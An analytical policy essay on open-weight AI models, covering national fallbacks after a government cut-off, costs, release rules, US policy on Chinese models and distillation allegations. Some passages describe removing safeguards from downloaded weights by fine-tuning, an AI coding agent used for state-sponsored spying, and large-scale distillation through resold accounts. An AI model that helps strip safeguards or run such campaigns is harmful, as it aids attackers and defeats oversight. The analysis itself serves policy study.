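The practical harm in June was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A European company that lost Fable had little reason to switch to open weights, because Opus was probably better than any open model at the time. The episode is stronger evidence of what a government can do than of how much harm a long cut-off would do. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions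 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Dependence and the example of Galileo

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey in Britain, drew a general argument from the episode in August. They start from cybersecurity, where attackers increasingly use capable models, so defenders need them too. A foreign government can withdraw the best models within days, without published criteria or compensation. Most states cannot replace them, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and the cost of keeping up compounds every year.

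They conclude that states should aim for assured access to good enough models, and propose combining several measures. Governments would negotiate guarantees with Washington and Beijing, including advance consultation and exemptions for allies, while controlling their own inference and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Small countries would pool their computing, and all countries would train and retain skilled people. Operators of critical infrastructure would use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, keep their own copy of an open model, and rehearse switching between them.

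Having a copy of the weights matters more than where the servers are. In June, customers who used Fable through the big cloud platforms lost access too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting an American service in France would not prevent such a cutoff either. An open model can't be cut off this way, because the developer plays no part in running it.

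Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as governments.

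The comparison with Galileo explains why friendly countries duplicate each other's technology, but it makes duplication look easier than it is. A navigation satellite still works after ten years, while a language model that old is useless for most current purposes, so an AI Galileo would have to be rebuilt every year or so at a rising price. Europe also took well over a decade to get Galileo from plan to first services. Galileo is therefore a better precedent for countries that want a backup than for countries that hope to match the leaders.

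A sceptic can point out that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the controls collapsed because software is easy to copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls which fail slowly still do harm, since a country could spend months or years without the best models while its attackers found other ways to get them. They are less persuasive on whether June was an aberration. They cite the new arrangements for government review of models before release, but admit that they are generalising from one case.

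Whether a fallback is worth buying depends on how likely a serious cut-off is and how much damage the fallback would prevent. Suppose the fallback costs $50 million a year and the chance of a serious cut-off is 5% a year, a figure invented for illustration. The fallback is then worth buying if it would prevent more than $1 billion of damage in a cut-off. For Britain, with an economy of nearly $4 trillion, that is 0.025% of a year's output, so the fallback looks cheap. For a country with an economy of $50 billion, it is 2%, so the spending is much harder to justify and there is good reason to share the cost with neighbours.

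### Four ways to use open weights

A government can run someone else's open model, adapt one, train a smaller model, or join others in training a frontier model. The options protect against different risks. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the national cost of running models and the cost of adapting them. The costs of the two training options are based on what Arcee and Reflection spend.

| Choice | Protects against | Does not protect against | Rough cost |
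|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing weights at home | Sudden loss of a foreign service; foreign access to sensitive data | An end to new releases; loss of chips | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapt existing weights | Neglect of local languages and needs | The same, plus faults in the original model | Under $10 million per model |
| Train a smaller national model | An end to foreign releases; unknown training data | Falling behind the frontier; loss of chips | About $20 million for a cheap run, plus staff and experiments |
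| Train a frontier model jointly | Dependence on foreign developers for the best models | Loss of chips; quarrels among partners | At least $2 billion to $3 billion a year |

A country that downloads a large model still needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3. At $4 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $2.2 million a year, so twenty such installations for government and critical infrastructure would cost about $45 million a year before staff and buildings.

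Under K3's licence, a ministry could use the model freely, but a large national cloud provider would need Moonshot's consent to offer it to local businesses. Models without this condition, such as DeepSeek's or Reflection's Beam, are a safer foundation for a public service even if they are weaker.

Adapting a model is the cheapest and most common choice. Some countries have adapted models to handle their languages well, which foreign developers may never bother to do. But adaptation does little to raise a model's general ability, and the country still needs a new foreign model whenever the old one falls too far behind.

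Training a smaller model from scratch makes sense mainly because it keeps a team in practice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $63 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A country with a competent team could therefore rebuild an older frontier model if foreign releases stopped, while one that had only run other people's models would first have to recruit a team.

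These three choices do little to fund the next generation of open models. A country that runs Kimi or Nemotron benefits from money that Moonshot's investors or Nvidia's shareholders have already spent. That is sensible for each country, but open models remain a fallback only as long as somebody else keeps paying to develop new ones.

### National capacity with a foreign partner

Some governments buy help from a foreign company. South Korea's deal with Reflection, which Washington brokered in March 2026, is the main example involving an open-weight developer. Reflection has to earn its money from services, so such contracts could help pay for open models if many governments signed them.

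Beam's weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, so neither Reflection nor the US government could take back a copy South Korea already had. South Korea would still depend on American chips, and on Reflection for the next version unless its own engineers learned to train one. The arrangement would protect South Korea best if Korean staff ended up with the training data, the code and enough computing power to retrain the model without Reflection.

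Such help can come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus with American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A national data centre may therefore free a country from dependence on an American cloud company but make it more dependent on an American chip maker.

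### A CERN or an Airbus for AI

Several proposals would share the cost of frontier training among states. They are usually patterned on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned for a public facility with about 100,000 AI chips to train open models. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a CERN for AI and estimated its cost at roughly €30–35 billion over three years.

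CERN spends somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, less than Reflection's computing contracts alone. A CERN for AI would need about ten times CERN's budget, and would need the money quickly.

When the European Commission announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, it compared the planned "gigafactories" to a CERN for AI. These are data centres that supply computing to whoever qualifies for it, so building one does not by itself produce an open model. InvestAI aims to raise €200 billion in public and private money, including €20 billion for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

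Other European schemes come closer to research but are much smaller or less definite. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a €107 million pilot to pool resources for AI in science. A month earlier it had announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together.

The French AI and Digital Council wants European governments to set aside part of the public supercomputers they already finance, such as Jupiter in Germany, for coordinated frontier research. It does not propose a share or a budget. Jupiter has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. A quarter of them, working at 40% of peak speed, could do the final training run for a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 24 days. That would be a serious contribution. However, Kimi K3 is much larger than K2.5, and the experiments before the final run would take far longer.

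The alternative is an "Airbus for AI", whose supporters want companies from several countries to build a competitive product together. France and Germany launched Airbus in 1970, Spain and Britain joined later, and governments lent it money that it repaid from sales. The approach suits open weights badly, because a consortium that gives its model away has no sales from which to repay a loan. Its members would either keep the best model closed, as most companies do, or treat the loans as grants.

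Open weights also weaken each country's reason to join. If ten countries shared a cost of $2.5 billion a year equally, each would pay $250 million, and an eleventh could download the same model for free. Members would get trained engineers, a say in what the model learns and a guarantee that releases continue, but a finance minister could still reasonably prefer to wait for open models from Nvidia or Moonshot. Smaller projects are easier to share. Woodward and Rogoyski point to Europe's shared supercomputers and to a machine in India that the United Arab Emirates financed and that runs on American chips.

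### When the fallback fails

Grogan argues that a government that holds a model's weights cannot lose the model because a supplier changes its policy. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, thinks the June ban will push European and Asian customers towards open models because "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on using them. Both are right about models already stored on a government's own machines. New models, the websites that distribute them and the chips that run them are all easier to cut off.

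If the leading open-model developers stopped publishing, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind closed models. Open models now trail by about four months on public tests, so a year without releases would widen the gap to about sixteen months if closed models kept improving at the same pace. Developers could stop for commercial reasons, as Alibaba's sale of its newest Max model by subscription suggests, or because Beijing ordered them to. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that China might restrict releases if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

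As a fallback, open models are already weaker for security work than general tests suggest. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance either. But if a government lost access to the best closed models and its attackers did not, it could expect K3 to miss weaknesses that those models find.

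Washington could also restrict Chinese weights. Reports in July that it was considering this prompted the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, to ask the government to distinguish between a service run by a foreign adversary and a downloaded model running on an American company's own machines. A ban that ignored this distinction would bind American hosts directly. It could also affect allies, since many of them reach open models through American cloud companies or through Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Washington might also require other countries to ban Chinese models in return for access to American ones, much as it limited the Emirates' cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download the weights now and own enough computing to run them. This would keep the models available if a website were blocked, but it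 wouldn't help if a government decided that American goodwill mattered more than using a Chinese model.

Chips are the hardest dependency to escape. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to send advanced chips anywhere except 18 allies and set quotas for most countries, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Poland and Switzerland were among the countries with quotas. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* reports that the same rule left open-source models uncontrolled. A country could therefore have downloaded any open model but lacked the chips to serve it widely. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 before its main requirements took effect, but the law that allowed it remains in force.

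A chip embargo would hurt more slowly than the June order did. A government could keep running the chips in its own data centre for years, though it could not expand the service. Chips it rented from an American cloud company could be cut off as quickly as Fable was. Huawei's chips are an alternative, but using them would mean depending on China and risking trouble with Washington. A few countries could also retaliate, including the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. That gives them bargaining power most countries lack when asking Washington to guarantee supply.

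## The case against releasing frontier weights

A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign state decides. Critics of open release object to this permanence because it also benefits people who want to misuse the model.

### What a developer cannot undo

A company that sells access to a closed model can still withdraw or fix it after launch, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Claude Fable 5, trained a new filter and put the model back on sale. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded or added the filter to them.

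Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. During post-training, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model usually refuses dangerous requests. A user can undo this by training the model on examples in which it complies. Closed services add filters that check requests and answers, but someone running the model themselves can leave those out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that small, seemingly harmless fine-tuning changes can do this, and that standard tests often miss it.

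Once the weights are released, the developer also cannot see what people do with its model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could spot the campaign because the agent ran through its own service. Had the group run an open model on its own machines, only the victims could have noticed. Even so, monitoring did not stop the group from getting into a few of its targets.

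People often discover what a model can do only after its release, when they find better prompts or connect it to new tools. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has a hidden danger, which would cause harm *H* if the weights were public, and that *T* months of closed use would reveal the danger with probability *q*. Waiting those months prevents expected harm of *p* × *q* × *H* and costs *b* × *T*, where *b* is the monthly value of open weights. If the chance of a hidden danger is 1%, the harm would be $50 billion, and three months of closed use would have an even chance of revealing the danger, waiting prevents $250 million of expected harm. The delay is then worthwhile if open weights are worth less than about $83 million a month.

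These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true values of *p* and *H*. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic would put *H* in the trillions, which could justify a long delay even if *p* were tiny. But *H* should include only the harm that this release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, *H* may be close to zero.

### How far the critics go

In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

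His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's. He writes that the most dangerous of these may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military, a risk that doesn't depend on whether China publishes weights. He worries about open weights mainly because people could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker ones.

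Amodei agrees with much of the July letter in favour of open weights, but disputes its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He thinks tests should settle the matter. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they are much less useful for predicting whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

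OpenAI signed the letter, and its objections are mainly to Chinese models. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, but the company had not explained how the framework would work (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Two weeks later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity (Global Times, *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

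The companies may be less restrained in private. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites New York Times reporting that both companies lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei's denial covers only a ban on open weights as a category, so the reporting and his denial could both be true.

Özcan and her co-authors have no closed model to sell, because they work at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, which also drew up a plan for a CERN for AI. They are stricter than Amodei in that they would allow a developer to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. They accept that some future models may never qualify.

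### Paying to arm an adversary

These objections are stronger when a government pays for the release. The Chinese army could download an American national model on the day it came out, and a licence would offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A release would also undercut the chip controls, which are meant to limit how much computation China can use for training, because the published weights would give China the results of American training for free.

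How much an adversary gains depends on how good the model is. Beam and Muse Spark Open trail the best Chinese models at coding, so they probably give China's army little it doesn't already have. But a national programme would aim for a better model, and if it produced one ahead of everything Chinese developers had, the Chinese army would get the same improvement as American hospitals.

Supporters can reply that Chinese developers would catch up within months anyway. That is plausible, since they have stayed close to the best closed models, but it also means the programme's lead would last only months. The stronger reply is that the civilian benefits are large and the military value of a general-purpose model is modest, though nobody has measured either.

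In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Simon Hedlin accepts that users can strip safeguards and that developers cannot recall weights, but concludes that America should publish more. He argues that less safe Chinese models would spread if America withdrew, and that Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree mutual safety standards if both countries had frontier open models to regulate. He proposes an advance market commitment, under which the government promises to pay any American developer whose open model meets set standards of performance and safety. He thinks it would need tens of billions of dollars.

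If payment depended on safety tests, the government would pay nothing for a model that failed them, but it could still pay for one with dangers nobody had thought to test for. The tests would also do little to prevent military use, because an army can use a model to write software or sort intelligence reports without asking it for anything a safety test would flag.

### Revenue that pays for research

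Free models may also reduce the income that pays for frontier research. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this argument in July 2026 posts that he and the company said did not reflect official policy. According to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, he warned that nobody could keep financing frontier development if everyone used models they largely did not pay for. He expected "full AI communism", in which the state supplies AI as public infrastructure. A national open-weight programme would be a modest step towards such a system.

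Suppose a closed developer has sales of $40 billion a year, spends half of that on running its models for customers and puts the rest into research. If competition from free models forces it to cut prices by a quarter, its margin on each token halves, and customers would have to use twice as many tokens to restore the research budget.

Braden Hancock, co-founder of the American company Snorkel AI, expects strong open models to reduce the frontier companies' profit margins while total use of AI grows, according to *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Сизов, 2026). Ball soon withdrew the claim that open-weight models necessarily slow the technology's development. Investors were nervous, and some AI companies' share prices fell in the week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic had still attracted most of the venture money committed to American start-ups in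 the first half of the year, before K3 came out.

Lower revenue at the frontier could hurt open models too. If OpenAI is right about Moonshot, some open developers learn from closed models, so they would have less to learn from if closed research slowed. People who think AI is advancing too fast, however, might welcome slower research.

Public money could also displace private money. A free national model would compete with Reflection's Beam for business customers, and Nvidia might spend less on Nemotron if the government supplied a better alternative. If every public dollar displaced 60 cents of private spending, a $1 billion programme would add only $400 million to total spending. Hedlin expects his scheme to attract private money instead, because a promised payment would help open-weight start-ups raise capital. His argument is more convincing for companies that struggle to find investors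 than for Nvidia or Meta, which can pay for a model without help.

### What closed developers stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while they warned about open models. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called Ball's post a confession to a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning the use of rules to keep competitors out. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the developers' announcements about dangerous models amount to spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but says that restrictions may favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

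Their commercial interest is a good reason to doubt claims that outsiders cannot check. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but it did not disclose the tests and thresholds behind that judgement. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek had meanwhile published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks are weak evidence about weapons capability, so R1's scores do not refute Anthropic's warning, but outsiders had no way to determine whether it was right.

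Anyone can check the argument from irreversibility by downloading a model, removing its safeguards and seeing that the developer has no way to intervene. Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its models closed doesn't refute that argument, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's commercial reasons to favour open weights don't refute their case either.

Anthropic's proposals differ in whether they would bind Anthropic itself. Mandatory testing would apply to Claude as well as Kimi, whereas chip controls and action against distillation mostly hold back Anthropic's competitors. Even a rule that applies to everyone can favour large companies. A $5 million testing bill would be trivial for Anthropic, but it would equal a quarter of what Arcee spent training Trinity Large. Exempting weaker models would reduce this problem.

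### Proposals between open and closed

Most critics who accept that some open models are safe want rules that depend on a model's abilities. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers would publish most models freely and restrict only those that cross defined risk thresholds. The table shows what four kinds of rule would permit in December 2026 if they applied to developers everywhere. The six-month delay is an example and would run from the day a model first went on sale.

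| Rule | What it would permit in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free release below a set level of dangerous ability | Small models such as Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer; the strongest Chinese models only if the level is high |
| Independent evaluation before release | Any model that passes |
| Access for vetted researchers only | Academic study of models that are now closed; no general or commercial use |
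| Release after six months | Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super now; Kimi K3 from 16 January 2027; Muse Spark 1.2 from 5 February 2027 |

The effect of a threshold depends almost entirely on where regulators set it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the report is right, a threshold at Mythos Preview's level would have blocked the Z.ai model. Kimi K3 would probably have passed, because it did much worse than the best closed models in government tests. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds together, since one country's rules cannot stop people from downloading a model released in another.

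Independent evaluation can be fast enough to be practical. Moonshot put K3 on sale on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, but they had no power to delay the release. A US executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days early. The European Union's voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release.

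Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without these tests. Repeated testing is much more useful for closed models, because if a test finds a new danger in an open model a year after release, users can take precautions but the developer cannot withdraw the model.

Under staged access, a developer would let approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases restrict who may see patients' data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that hides the weights. Staged access would help scientists but not the businesses and governments that want to run a model themselves. One leak would also make the model permanently open. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online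 within about a week.

Some companies have already delayed open releases voluntarily. OpenAI postponed its first gpt-oss models in 2025, citing safety concerns, and Meta published Muse Spark Open ten weeks after it began selling the closed version. A delay gives people time to find dangers while the developer can still respond, but it sets back a developer that is already behind. After six months, even a frontier laboratory's best model would probably trail Chinese open models. Unless Chinese developers accepted the same rule, the delay would remove much of the reason for an American programme.

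If a technical safeguard proved reliable, governments could safely allow the release of stronger models and might have less need for stricter release rules. Researchers are trying to make safety training resist later changes. They are also trying to erase dangerous knowledge from finished models, a method called unlearning. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but at an early stage, and it is unclear whether the erasure would survive a determined attempt to retrain the model. Amodei also points to work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training.

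### What Washington decided about Chinese models

The launch of Kimi K3 set off a debate in the Trump administration about restricting Chinese open models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions the same day. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. In late July the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

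Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions. The administration shelved them for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. Some researchers also opposed restrictions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

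By mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-model developer on its trade blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Z.ai was on the list for other reasons, but its models remained free to download. The main new restriction since then, the November rule on renting chips overseas, requires data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

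In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They wanted to discourage companies from relying on the models, but without angering industry or Beijing. Enforcing even this rule could be awkward, since a US government website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

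Congress has not settled the matter either. Even the ban that the House committees propose would let most private companies keep using Chinese models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. At the end of November, most American companies could still download and run any Chinese open model.

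## Whether any sponsor can keep paying as costs rise

American companies can keep downloading new Chinese open models only while somebody pays to train them. Lambert expects the rising cost of frontier models to stop most sponsors from releasing anything close to them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. Both trends are real, so whether sponsors can keep paying depends on how fast each one moves.

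### How fast the frontier gets more expensive

Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in cost at two to three and a half times a year. Much of that range comes from the choice of period. Epoch AI's rate of 2.4 (margin of error 2.0 to 3.1) covers the hardware and energy for final training runs since 2016. For the years since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher rate of 3.5. The same page reports that the computing used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, while the performance that a dollar of chips buys grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.4, which is consistent with the 3.5 estimate.

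The companies' own spending has grown at least as fast. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its share prospectus separates spending on research from spending on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.2 billion of computing in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.9 billion in the same period of 2026, almost five times as much.

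Anthropic could afford its rising research computing costs because its revenue grew even faster, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Those costs were slightly more than its revenue in the first period and a little over a third of it in the second. A sponsor that gives its model away has no comparable income to cover such increases.

The growth in training costs may slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used in the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the largest runs would use twice the share of the world's new chips every year, which cannot go on for long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Money is also a limit, as Epoch AI estimates that the industry's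 capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. If training runs grew only as fast as the supply of chips, their cost would rise about 1.7-fold a year. That would help sponsors, but they would still have to pay about five times as much after three years.

The calculations below use 2.5-fold, which is near the long-run estimate and well under the recent one.

### The follower's discount

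A developer that trails the leader can spend less than the leader did, because the computing needed for a given capability falls over time. If it falls *r*-fold a year, a follower *t* years behind needs 1/*r*ᵗ of the leader's computing to reach the same capability.

Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* is six. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one capability scale. The paper first estimates how much capability rises with computing alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at several sizes. It then attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models over time to better methods. Capability rises by *k* for each unit of the logarithm of computing, and by a further 0.297 a year from better methods. With *k* averaging 0.168, the computing needed for a given capability falls each year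 by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

The value of *k* is uncertain. Llama and Llama 2 imply fivefold and fourfold yearly falls, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one, and the paper has no explanation for the difference. Its full range runs from 1 to 50, and other estimates don't narrow this much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, all between about three and four. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a rate of 16 to 60, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, which is closer to what matters to a follower. The post settles on about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, commented that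 he thought the post's figure was too high.

The table gives a follower's computing bill as a share of what the leader paid for the same capability. The last column shows how much further behind a follower falls each year if its budget never grows and the leader's costs rise 2.5-fold.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Four months behind | Six months behind | A year behind | Ground lost each year on a fixed budget |
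|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 69% | 58% | 33% | 5½ months |
| 6-fold | 55% | 41% | 17% | 4 months |
| 20-fold | 37% | 22% | 5% | 3 months |
| 50-fold | 27% | 14% | 2% | 2 months |

At the central estimate of how fast methods improve, a sponsor six months behind the leader pays about 41% of the leader's bill. Cheaper chips would reduce that to about a third in dollars. If methods did not improve at all, waiting would save money only through cheaper chips. At the fastest estimated rate of improvement, the sponsor would pay a seventh of the leader's bill.

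The discount lowers the follower's bill but does not stop it from growing. If the leader's cost rises 2.5-fold a year, the cost of staying six months behind rises just as fast. A follower that pays 41% of the leader's cost today will, in a year, pay about what the leader pays now. Even a 50-fold rate would delay that by only about another year.

A sponsor that cannot raise its budget could still reasonably keep spending the same amount, because at the central estimate its models would fall about four months further behind the best closed models each year. An open model that trails by six months in 2026 would trail by about a year and a half in 2029. It would be a poor substitute for the best closed model, but it might still be good enough for sorting a company's documents or running a help desk.

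The discount applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI's earlier study found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, and going second does not make engineers cheaper. Followers may still save on research, because the leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower often knows from published papers or the leader's product that a particular ability is achievable. Nobody has a good estimate of that saving.

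### Distillation and the allegations against Chinese firms

Developers can make the discount larger by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves distilled models out, so its sixfold rate does not include this saving. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank behind the index of national AI projects, notes that the Allen Institute used distillation for Olmo 3. It reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or of firms under its jurisdiction.

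Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they have detected. Anthropic, whose report is the most detailed, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The three companies regard this as a breach of their terms of service, which is a different offence from breaking in and copying the weights.

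Distillation is attractive because it can replace some of the expensive trial and error of post-training for comparatively little money. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 80 billion tokens and cost $4 million at Fable's list price for output. Those tokens would amount to about a third of one per cent of the text on which Reflection trained Beam, which is too little to replace pre-training.

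In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused and called distillation the core of all these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the firms reached American models through grey-market resellers known as transfer stations, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and got models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning. They believe Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

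Some details don't fit well with the claim that distillation is the core. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic had sold Fable for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot unveiled K3, so that data can only have affected the last stages of training. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first came out. The agencies may mean later versions of the two models, and even if they got the dates wrong, the extraction could still have happened.

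DeepSeek had already answered the charge about R1 during the peer review of its *Nature* paper, published in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web text used to train the base model might include text written by other models. Fudan University in Shanghai instead questions the accusers' motives. Its account refers to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation and presents the American companies' cooperation against it as an effort to curb Chinese competitors.

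Estimates of how much distillation helps are mostly opinions. The House committees concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the American lead might be far larger without distillation. It cites the steady lag of a few months that Chinese models have shown since early 2025, which it attributes to a cycle of copying and release. But followers who learn from published research and raise their budgets in line with the leaders' would probably also stay a steady distance behind.

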